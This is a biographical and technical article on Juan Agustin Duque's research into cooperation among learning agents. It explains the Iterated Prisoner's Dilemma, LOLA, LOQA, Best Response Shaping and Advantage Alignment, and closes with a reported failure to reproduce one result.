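# Juan Agustin Duque: career and research on cooperation among learning agents

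## Education, posts and collaborators

Juan Agustin Duque is a doctoral student in computer science at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, advised by Aaron Courville. He works on multi-agent reinforcement learning, which means training several AI agents by trial and reward in a shared environment, usually without a common goal. His best-known work is Advantage Alignment, a training method he introduced with Aghajohari and colleagues in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They presented it as an oral paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

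Most of Duque's papers address social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse than if everyone had cooperated. Duque and colleagues give climate change as a large-scale example, since each country profits from growth but all suffer if none cuts emissions. According to them, deep reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with games where the players have identical or directly opposed goals. Social dilemmas are general-sum games that fall between these extremes, and in them the usual training methods tend to produce agents that hurt each other and themselves.

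In November 2025, Duque's personal site described him as a third-year PhD student. He started in August 2022, so he probably wrote that text before the autumn of 2025. His March 2026 CV lists him as still in the doctoral programme, with visiting posts at Oxford and Leiden. In November 2026, Mila's directory still listed his publications. The newest was a paper on language models that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted on 3 November. There is no public sign of a thesis defence or a new job since then, so he is most likely still a student, now in his fifth year.

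### Career

Duque did his bachelor's degree at Georgia Tech from 2014 to 2018, and worked there on reinforcement learning with Charles Isbell and Michael Loss. His CV then lists internships at Google and Microsoft, and a job as a software engineer at Microsoft from 2019 to 2020. He next did a master's in engineering at Princeton (2020–2022), where he joined the natural language processing group and worked with Karthik Narasimhan. He also interned at LinkedIn in 2021.

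Duque began his doctorate at Mila in August 2022. His CV lists only Courville as PhD advisor, but its research experience section also lists Gauthier Gidel as a second advisor. In October 2025 Duque added a visiting post at Oxford with Shimon Whiteson and Jakob Foerster, who both helped found the line of research he works in. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method LOLA, and Whiteson is one of its six authors. Duque began a second visiting post, at Leiden, in February 2026.

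Duque describes his research as combining multi-agent reinforcement learning, game theory and scalable algorithms. He applies it to social dilemmas, climate policy simulators, negotiation between large language models, and games. He says he enjoys "turning rigorous theory into efficient algorithms" that help AI systems reason and coordinate. This broadly describes his papers, which usually start with a derivation, followed by an attempt to make it efficient enough for problems larger than toy examples.

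A search found no talk, interview or post by Duque on AI risk or governance. His advisor, Courville, has made the public case for the work. In *From Conflict to Cooperation*, Courville (2025) presented Advantage Alignment and its extensions as a way to align AI agents with one another, and discussed their implications for language-model negotiation and dilemmas over shared resources.

### Collaborators

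Courville is a full professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium. According to Mila's *Aaron Courville* profile, he is a founding member of the institute, and he wrote a standard textbook on deep learning with Ian Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio. He co-authored the papers on LOQA, Best Response Shaping and Advantage Alignment, the three methods for training cooperative agents that Duque helped develop in 2023 and 2024.

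Milad Aghajohari has been Duque's closest co-author. They are the first two authors listed on both Advantage Alignment and *LOQA* (2024), with an asterisk beside each name, which usually indicates equal contribution. Aghajohari lists two research directions on his website: improving reasoning in language models through reinforcement learning, and developing algorithms for general-sum games, where "naive RL fails badly". He and Duque also co-wrote *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, the paper accepted in November 2026, which combines the two directions. Mila now lists Aghajohari among its alumni.

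Tim Cooijmans interned at Google Brain and DeepMind during his PhD at Mila, which he finished in 2023. He came to games from the study of how neural networks learn. He writes in his CV that gradient descent fails in multi-agent settings "in a way that I think can teach us something about learning in general". He too is a co-author of LOQA, Best Response Shaping and Advantage Alignment, and his Mila page also lists him as an alumnus.

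Gidel is the group's game theorist and an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. His interests, according to Mila's *Gauthier Gidel* page, lie at the intersection of game theory, optimisation and machine learning. He is also listed on the team page of LawZero, the non-profit AI safety organisation that Bengio founded. The publication list on ML Anthology's *Duque, Juan Agustin* page shows five authors for the 2024 workshop version of Advantage Alignment and seven for the 2025 conference version, which added Gidel and Razvan Ciuca. The same list includes a second paper by Gidel and Duque, with Quentin Bertrand and the economist Emilio Calvano, on how simple learning algorithms can come to collude.

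### The Prisoner's Dilemma

All of these authors return to the Prisoner's Dilemma as a test case. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Aghajohari and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the agent's reward first and the opponent's second. Foerster and colleagues used the same payoffs for LOLA.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
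| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* gives the payoffs as years in prison. Each player serves one year if both stay loyal and two if both betray. If only one betrays, that player goes free and the other serves three years.

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3). Two rational players therefore both defect and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

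In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, players repeat the game, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. It is still an equilibrium for both players to always defect, in which case each gets −2 a round. Another equilibrium is for both to play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move, and each then gets −1 a round.

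Defecting once against tit-for-tat gains an agent one point immediately but loses it two in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates and the agent, having returned to cooperation, gets −3 instead of −1. Learning agents multiply a reward one round ahead by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the defection lowers the agent's total reward when $2\gamma > 1$. Foerster and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.96, which makes cooperating with a reciprocating partner a much better plan than defecting, but it is difficult to get two learning agents to discover this.

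### What a learning agent computes

A reinforcement learning agent acts by a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, when players remember only one round, the state is the last pair of moves, or nothing at the start. A policy is then five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible pairs. In larger games, a neural network computes the action probabilities, and training adjusts its parameters, written $\theta$.

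The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total discounted reward the agent expects from that point on. The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the same expectation once the agent has taken action $a$. The difference between them is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. When there is another player, the reward also depends on that player's action, so Duque and colleagues write the Q-value and the advantage as functions of both actions.

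In a single round where both players choose at random with even odds, cooperating earns the agent −2 on average and defecting −1, so the state is worth −1.5. Cooperating therefore has an advantage of −0.5 and defecting +0.5. Policy gradient methods, which most of Duque's work uses, raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the others. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard policy gradient method, also limits how much each update can change the policy. In self-play, a common way to train in symmetric games, the agent plays with copies of itself.

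The example shows why ordinary learners end in mutual defection. A naive learner improves its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $p$ no matter what the agent did before, as an untrained opponent roughly does. The expected reward is then $-3 + 2p$ for cooperating and $-2 + 2p$ for defecting. Defecting is better by one point for every $p$, so each update makes it more likely. The opponent learns the same way, and once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone.

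Naive learners could escape mutual defection by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, but this works mainly because the other player learns from it, and a naive learner's update ignores that effect. Sandholm and Crites saw simple learners settle into permanent defection in 1996. In the 50 training runs of Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent defection. Naive learners don't always end up defecting, and Duque's collusion paper with Bertrand, Calvano and Gidel is about one exception.

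### LOLA and opponent shaping

LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, drops the assumption that the opponent stands still. Write $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ for the agent's expected return when the two players have parameters $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. A naive learner climbs this function in $\theta^1$ alone. A LOLA agent climbs

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

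This is the return it will get after the opponent has taken one learning step of size $\eta$ to improve its own return $V^2$. The step depends on $\theta^1$, because what the opponent finds profitable depends on how the agent treats it. The agent can therefore differentiate through the step and ask which change in its own policy would make the opponent learn something useful. To first order, with $\delta$ as the agent's own step size, the update is

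$$\delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\, \left(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\right)^{T} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first term is naive learning. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how the agent's return would change if the opponent's policy changed, and the mixed derivative measures how the agent can change the direction in which the opponent learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent does better when the opponent cooperates more, and it can encourage this by cooperating in return. The second term therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity out of self-interest, without a separate reward for cooperating.

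Foerster and colleagues first tested the rule with exact derivatives. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with about 21% for naive pairs. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, their average fell to −1.17 and the probability of tit-for-tat to about 66%, while naive pairs stayed at −1.98. OpenAI, which hosted much of the work, presented LOLA in *Learning to model other minds* (2017) as "a small step towards agents that model other minds".

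A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. In a separate set of runs, two naive learners got −1.99 each. If one of them switched to LOLA, the switcher got −1.28 and the naive one −1.54, and if both switched they got −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues then tried an opponent that assumes it is facing a LOLA agent and shapes that agent's learning in turn. It got −1.17 against LOLA's −1.14, so it gained no advantage. These results are encouraging evidence of stability, but they cover only opponents that learn by following gradients, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

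Researchers now use "opponent shaping" for any training that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what the other agents learn. Duque and his co-authors distinguish two approaches in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). One makes assumptions about the opponent's learning algorithm, as LOLA does. The other treats training as a meta-game in which each move is a change of policy.

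LOLA is still a useful baseline. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) includes an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament among nine methods, on a different payoff scale where higher is better. A LOLA variant came second with a mean payoff of 1.96 per round, and the naive learner came eighth with 1.64.

LOLA has clear weaknesses as a practical tool. The basic version needs access to the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that infers them from behaviour, but its agents cooperated less. In a grid game with coins of two colours, they picked up their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for agents that could see the parameters. LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, since each treats the other as a naive learner. The weakness that matters most for Duque's work is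 the amount of computation and memory LOLA needs. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that an agent can differentiate through an opponent's learning steps only one after another, and that each step adds to a large computation that the agent must keep in memory. This hardly matters with the small policies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it becomes a heavy burden when the opponent is a complex neural network.

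## First papers at Mila, 2023–2024

Duque's first papers at Mila address two problems from the previous section: the defection of naive learners and the amount of computation LOLA requires. The collusion paper proves that a simple kind of naive learner can learn to cooperate without opponent shaping. Best Response Shaping and LOQA still use opponent shaping but, unlike LOLA, don't differentiate through the opponent's learning steps.

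### Q-learners that collude

In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with one Q-value for each action in each state. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, gets reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then moves the table entry a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of its best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

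Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it explores by picking another one. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory of one round, the table has only eight entries, one for each action after each of the four possible pairs of moves.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learners in self-play, where both players choose moves from the same Q-table. Only three policies are stable in this setting, meaning that agents who follow them learn Q-values that lead to the same policy. These are always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat is not stable. Grim trigger here cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift", cooperates if both players made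 the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the agents move from always defecting to Pavlov. They start after a round of mutual defection, with Q-values that favour defection in every state, and they never explore. The initial Q-values for cooperating must be optimistic, within limits. In their experiments, Bertrand and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3.6 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector got 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. Permanent defection is then worth $2/(1-0.6) = 5$ and permanent cooperation 9. Here, the Q-value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 5 and 6.5. The Q-value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9, and above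 the value of defecting after mutual defection.

At first both players defect every round, so only the Q-value of defecting after mutual defection changes. It falls towards 5 until it drops below the optimistic value of cooperating, and both players then try cooperation. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two, and the Q-value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. Once it drops below the value of cooperating, both players cooperate every round and have learned the Pavlov strategy.

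This works because the two players share a table and never explore, so they always make the same move and neither ever cooperates alone. The usual argument for defection assumes the opponent's move stays fixed when the agent changes its own, which is false in self-play. Exploration occasionally breaks the symmetry, but Bertrand and colleagues prove that the agents still reach a cooperative policy with high probability if $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are small enough (they count the alternating phase as cooperative). In their simulations, agents with an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 never learned to cooperate. A neural-network version of Q-learning, which they first trained against a random opponent, also went from always defecting to Pavlov.

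The payoffs matter as well. Pavlov punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, so it deters a defector only if that round costs more than the defection gained:

$$\gamma > \frac{r_{DC} - r_{CC}}{r_{CC} - r_{DD}}$$

Here $r_{DC}$ is the reward of a lone defector, and $r_{CC}$ and $r_{DD}$ are the rewards for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The threshold is 0.125 in the experiments. With the previous section's payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, it is 1, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium for any discount factor below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the version of the game in which Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA.

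Reinforcement learning researchers usually welcome this kind of result as cooperation, but economists call it collusion because they have sellers in mind. If two competing firms let learning algorithms set their prices, keeping prices high corresponds to cooperating and undercutting the rival corresponds to defecting. When both cooperate, the firms gain and their customers pay higher prices. Collusion between sellers violates antitrust law, but algorithms may arrive at the same prices without anyone at the firms agreeing to them. Calvano and other economists had already shown in simulations that Q-learners can keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Bertrand and colleagues also cite Assad, Clark and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations after pricing software spread there from 2017 and found that profit margins rose only where several competitors used it.

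Earlier theory mostly dealt with Q-learners that have no memory. Such agents can't react to a price cut, so their high prices aren't sustained by a threat of punishment. Pavlov players do punish, and neither can gain by deviating alone, which brings the result closer to what economists mean by collusion. However, the proof depends on self-play, a serious limit for the pricing case because rival firms would not normally share a Q-table. Bertrand and colleagues left a proof for separate learners to future work. They point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which such learners kept switching strategies but mostly played Pavlov.

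### The Coin Game and the rival methods

Duque and his co-authors tested both of their shaping methods on the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). LOLA agents had also played this game. A red and a blue player move around a grid, usually three squares by three, on which red or blue coins appear. A player gets +1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Lu, Willi and colleagues point out in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) that two greedy players who take every coin average zero. Two players who take only their own colour average about 0.35 per move.

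The game has the incentives of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating or defecting takes a sequence of moves. An agent needs a neural network for its policy, and it has to learn to reach coins before it can learn which ones to leave alone. The game is still an imperfect test. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) argues that simple shaping strategies are enough in it. For example, when both players and a coin are on the same square, one of the players has almost certainly just defected, so an agent can detect the defection from the current position alone.

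Before Duque's papers, two methods had produced agents that cooperate with cooperators in the Coin Game and resist defectors. One was POLA, which Zhao, Grosse and colleagues proposed in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). They found that LOLA's update depends on how a network encodes its policy, so two networks that behave identically can learn different things. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in permanent defection even in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. POLA penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, and assumes that the opponent learns in the same way. Exact updates are usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues approximate them by taking several gradient steps and differentiating through them.

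Lu and colleagues took the meta-game approach in M-FOS, where a "meta-policy" chooses the agent's next policy after each full episode of the ordinary game. The agent doesn't need to know how its opponent learns, and it can plan over many of the opponent's updates. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA. But the meta-game is a much larger learning problem, which grows with the size of the policies.

### Best Response Shaping

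POLA looks only a few learning steps ahead, so an opponent that keeps optimising against a finished POLA agent can exploit it. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the agent against an opponent, called the detective, that approximates the best response to the agent's current behaviour.

Training a new best response after every change to the agent would take too long. The detective is therefore a single network that receives information about the agent's policy as an input. It gathers this information through short simulations from the current state. The detective tries each available action and then plays at random, while the agent follows its own policy. The detective's average return after each action shows how well that action fares given the agent's reactions. In the Coin Game, it used 16 simulations of four moves each.

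The detective learns to maximise its own return against past versions of the agent, with some noise added to their parameters for variety. The agent in turn trains against the detective with the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^1 \sum_t \Big(\nabla_{\theta^1} \log \pi^1(a_t|s_t) + \nabla_{\theta^1} \log \pi^2(b_t|\pi^1, s_t)\Big)\right]$$

where $R^1$ is the agent's return, $a_t$ its action and $b_t$ the detective's. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second exists because the detective's choice depends on the agent's policy $\pi^1$. It changes that policy so that the detective becomes more likely to choose actions that benefit the agent.

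Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether the trained agents were exploitable by matching them with a tree-search opponent, which also approximates a best response by simulating many continuations of the game against the agent before each move. In the Coin Game, this opponent always cooperated with their agents. Against POLA agents, it sometimes defected and earned more than it would have from full cooperation.

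Best Response Shaping agents averaged 0.33 against copies of themselves, close to the 0.34 that unconditional cooperators got, while POLA agents got 0.23. POLA agents did better against a constant defector, scoring −0.03 compared with −0.11 for Best Response Shaping agents. An agent that never retaliates gets about −0.31. POLA agents were more inclined to defect in general, so their better score doesn't mean they are better at retaliating. When the two kinds of agent played each other, Best Response Shaping agents answered a defection with a defection in 84% of the cases where they had just cooperated. POLA agents did so in only 31%, from a much smaller sample of 72 cases, and in 44% of games they did not open with cooperation.

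The agent also needs a third kind of training, in which it plays against itself. Without it, the agents learned something close to extortion in the Coin Game. They gave the tree-search opponent just enough reason to cooperate, kept most of the gains, and failed to cooperate with their own copies. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games this self-play step is equivalent to training on the sum of both players' rewards. The agents' cooperation with each other therefore comes partly from a shared reward, which makes it weaker evidence that self-interest alone can produce cooperation. The method handles only two players, and each run took 48 hours on half of an A100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

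### LOQA

LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, grew out of Best Response Shaping and appeared at ICLR in 2024. It does away with the detective. Aghajohari and colleagues replace it with an assumption about how the opponent behaves, namely that it chooses actions by a softmax over its Q-values:

$$\pi^2(b|s) \approx \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

The better an action is for the opponent, the more often the opponent takes it. In their conference slides, *Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) give the example of an opponent with four actions worth 1.0, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.2. The opponent picks the second action 63% of the time, or 51% if the value of that action falls to 1.5.

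The opponent's Q-values depend on what the agent will do later in the game, so the agent can change them by changing its own policy. To find out how, it uses the games it has just played. After the opponent takes action $b_t$, the agent adds up the discounted rewards that the opponent went on to receive:

$$\hat{Q}^2(s_t, b_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r^2_k$$

The agent's own moves influenced these rewards. The standard estimator for policy gradients can therefore measure how the sum would change if the agent made each of those moves more or less likely. The agent puts this estimate into the softmax for the action the opponent actually took, and uses a learned Q-function for the other actions. The result is a model of the opponent, $\hat{\pi}^2$, that responds to the agent's parameters. LOQA then adds one term to the ordinary policy gradient:

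$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A^1_t\, \nabla_{\theta^1} \log \hat{\pi}^2(b_t|s_t)\right]$$

The new term changes the agent's policy to make the opponent's action more rewarding for the opponent if it was good for the agent (the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ in that round is positive), and less rewarding if it was bad for the agent. Duque and his co-authors later proved that LOQA is a form of Advantage Alignment.

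Aghajohari and colleagues illustrate the effect with the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players start by choosing at random. If the agent becomes more likely to defect after the opponent defects, it lowers the opponent's Q-value for defecting, and the opponent learns to defect less. If the agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the opponent cooperates, it raises the opponent's Q-value for cooperating.

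With the payoffs from the previous section, an opponent facing a random agent gains one point more by defecting than by cooperating, so under the softmax it defects 73% of the time. If the agent responds to a defection by defecting 75% of the time instead of 50%, the opponent loses an average of half a point in the next round, or 0.48 after discounting at $\gamma = 0.96$. The advantage of defecting shrinks to 0.52 and the probability of defection to 63%. Against full tit-for-tat, defecting is worth 0.92 less than cooperating, and the opponent defects 28% of the time.

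In the experiment, LOQA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes. They fell a little short of it, partly because once both players cooperate all the time, each agent sees hardly any defections and becomes less likely to punish them.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained ten LOQA agents on the three-by-three Coin Game. The table compares their average rewards per move with those of the earlier methods. The reward for POLA against itself comes from the Best Response Shaping experiments.

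| Agent | Against itself | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.34 to 0.35 | −0.31 |
| Best Response Shaping | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |

The methods that cooperate best with themselves also lose the most to a defector, and LOQA is in the middle on both measures. LOQA's main advantage is faster training, which took about 2 hours on an A100, compared with 8 hours for POLA, because a LOQA update takes about as much computation as an ordinary policy gradient update. LOQA also relies less on self-play than Best Response Shaping does. LOQA agents trained without self-play were somewhat less cooperative with each other but performed almost as well overall.

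The difference is much larger on bigger grids, where coins are further away and an agent needs several moves to retaliate. Aghajohari and colleagues rescaled the rewards for distance and set a "strong" threshold, which required a reward of at least 0.2 between agents of the same kind and at least −0.2 against a constant defector. They trained three agents per method on each grid size. Every LOQA run met the threshold on grids up to six by six, and one run failed at seven by seven. All POLA and M-FOS runs failed on grids larger than three by three. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster.

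The comparison is somewhat uneven because the team kept the published settings for POLA and M-FOS on every grid but gave LOQA larger batches of games to reduce noise. Better tuning might have helped both methods on the four-by-four grid, for example. It would probably not have closed the whole gap, since POLA still has to simulate and store the opponent's learning steps.

LOQA's main weakness is its assumption that opponents act on Q-values. This assumption reduces the computation it needs, but it means LOQA can't shape an opponent that follows a fixed rule or learns in a very different way. LOQA also requires a discrete set of actions, which rules out choices such as how much to invest or what price to offer. In the experiments, the agents had access to the opponent's true Q-function. An agent could learn its own estimate instead, but Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledged in their slides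 that this is harder if it doesn't know what the opponent is rewarded for. They also listed as open problems games with more than two players and more complex environments, such as Melting Pot (a suite of multi-agent games) and the climate negotiation simulator RICE-N.

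## Advantage Alignment, 2024–2025

Duque and colleagues began their paper on Advantage Alignment with the conflicts that can arise when AI systems act for people, from language-model assistants to autonomous vehicles. Because users' interests can conflict, two systems that are each aligned with their own user can still leave both users worse off. In the first version, from June 2024, they added that these systems decide too quickly and too opaquely for people to supervise every decision. They concluded that agents need to be able to align their interests with one another on their own.

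The conference version of 2025 added a theorem about Nash equilibria and a much larger game with seven players.

### Deriving the modified advantage

The method assumes that every agent learns to maximise its own expected return. It also assumes that an opponent picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the action's Q-value for the opponent. This is LOQA's softmax with an added parameter $\beta$, which sets how strongly the opponent favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the opponent picks at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action. Because the opponent maximises its own return, the agent can influence the opponent's behaviour by changing what an action is worth to the opponent.

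LOQA adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient that makes the opponent more likely to take actions that are good for the agent. Duque and colleagues simplify this term by dropping the denominator of the softmax, so that the log-probability of the opponent's action is just $\beta$ times its Q-value. They then only need to work out how the agent's policy affects that Q-value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the rest of the game. They keep only the agent's effect on the rest of the game, where making one of the agent's moves more likely helps the opponent in proportion to the opponent's advantage in that round.

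An opponent's action that was good for the agent therefore gives the agent a reason to make later moves that are good for the opponent. Each of the agent's moves collects such reasons from all the earlier rounds. Adding them up gives an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Here $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the agent's and the opponent's advantages in the current round $t$. The sum covers the agent's advantages $A^1_k$ in all earlier rounds $k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes older rounds count less. The number $\beta$ now sets the weight of the whole added term.

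Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent had advantages of 1 and 0.5 in the first two rounds. In the third round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.3 for the agent and 0.4 for the opponent. The discounted history is $0.81 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.26$, and so

$$A^* = -0.3 + 0.9 \times 1.26 \times 0.4 \approx 0.15$$

A naive learner would update on only the −0.3 and become less likely to cooperate, while an agent using Advantage Alignment becomes more likely to cooperate. If the first two advantages had been −1 and −0.5 instead, $A^*$ would be about −0.75, and the agent's probability of cooperating would fall faster than a naive learner's.

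The June 2024 version weighted all earlier rounds equally. In their experiments, Duque and colleagues replaced the discounting with a factor of $1/(1+t)$, which makes the history roughly an average of the agent's past advantages. They found that this worked better in practice.

### Four cases

The added term multiplies the agent's accumulated past advantages by the opponent's current advantage, so its sign depends on the signs of both. The names in the table come from the first version.

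| Agent's history | Effect of the action on the opponent | The added term makes the action | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | More likely | Cooperative |
| Good | Bad | Less likely | Empathetic |
| Bad | Good | Less likely | Vengeful |
| Bad | Bad | More likely | Spiteful |

After a good history, the agent acts as if it also cared about the opponent's reward, but after a bad one, the added term pushes it to lower that reward, even if this also lowers its own. Duque and colleagues called this spiteful behavior counterintuitive and suggested that it serves as a deterrent, like mutually assured destruction. An agent trained on the sum of both players' rewards has no such deterrent, because it values the opponent's reward regardless of what the opponent has done.

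The sum of the agent's past advantages is a rough guide to the opponent's conduct. An advantage compares an outcome with what the agent expected, so the sum can turn negative because of bad luck or the agent's own mistakes. The agent would then learn to punish an opponent that had done nothing wrong.

### Use with PPO

PPO needs only one change. Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Duque and colleagues maximise

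$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{r A^*,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^*\right\}\right]$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. This is the usual PPO objective with $A^*$ in place of the agent's own advantage. If $A^*$ is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the action is $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before. Duque and colleagues call this version Proximal Advantage Alignment. It did better than the plain version in the seven-player game, while the plain version did better in the Coin Game and in a negotiation game.

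Unlike LOLA, both versions avoid differentiating through the opponent's learning steps. They also work with continuous actions, such as the size of an offer, because Advantage Alignment drops LOQA's softmax denominator. With continuous actions, that denominator would be an intractable integral over every possible action.

The agent needs a second network to estimate the opponent's value function, which it trains on the opponent's rewards. The blog post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* calls the method much easier to reason about than LOLA, but points out that the agent must see the opponent's rewards and estimate the opponent's advantage well enough, though the theory doesn't define "well enough". An agent facing a more capable opponent could not easily check its estimate. The post also notes that if every agent keeps a separate estimate for every other agent,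 the number of estimates grows with the square of the number of agents. Sharing estimates during training can avoid this.

### Three theorems

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term can also be written as a sum of products of the two players' advantages. LOLA pairs up different rounds and weights each product by how often the situation occurs. The proof requires the gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, taken over all states and actions, to form an orthonormal basis. Roughly, the opponent must be able to change the log-probability of one action without affecting any other. No real policy can meet this condition exactly, because the probabilities in a state add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. The theorem is best read as evidence that LOLA and Advantage Alignment share a mechanism, not as proof that they compute the same update when the opponent is a neural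 network.

The result for LOQA is closer. Under the softmax assumption, its shaping term equals that of Advantage Alignment except that LOQA multiplies each past advantage by

$$1 - \tilde{\pi}^2(b_k|s_k)$$

where $\tilde{\pi}^2(b_k|s_k)$ is the estimated probability of the action $b_k$ that the opponent took in state $s_k$. If the opponent was 90% likely to take that action, LOQA gives the round a tenth of its full weight. Advantage Alignment gives every round its full weight, apart from discounting, because the factor comes from the denominator it drops.

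The third theorem is that Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria. If the agents' networks can represent an equilibrium and the agents are already playing it, the update leaves their policies unchanged. In equilibrium, all the actions a player uses are equally good for that player, so their advantages are zero and the added term vanishes.

The added term therefore won't pull agents out of a good equilibrium such as mutual tit-for-tat. But the theorem applies equally to bad equilibria, so the term also won't push two agents that have settled into permanent defection towards cooperation. The theorem doesn't cover whether agents reach a good equilibrium, which depends on where they start and how much they explore.

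### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game

In all their experiments, Duque and colleagues trained the agents, froze their policies and then matched them with a range of other policies. This tests whether the agents learned a good strategy, but not directly whether they can shape an opponent that is still learning, which the LOLA experiments did test.

In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played 16 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, using a recurrent network that could remember the whole game. Over ten training runs, the average policy came close to tit-for-tat. Each experiment took 50 minutes on an A100 GPU.

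A later team could not reproduce this result when it tried to include Advantage Alignment in the tournaments of *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, described earlier. Duque and colleagues had not released code for the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, and a port of their released code for other games did not reach the published policy. The team then rebuilt the method on LOQA's code with the published settings. The original paper doesn't give its payoffs, so the team did three runs with the payoffs used for LOLA and three with every payoff raised by 1.5. All six runs failed a test the team had fixed in advance. LOQA passed in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. The team left both methods out, so the tournaments provide no evidence on how either compares with its rivals.

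Six failed runs of a rebuilt method are weak evidence that the original result was wrong, since a small difference in the code could have caused the failures. They do suggest that the method is sensitive to details the paper leaves out. The team did reproduce the published Prisoner's Dilemma results for most of the other methods it checked, including M-FOS.

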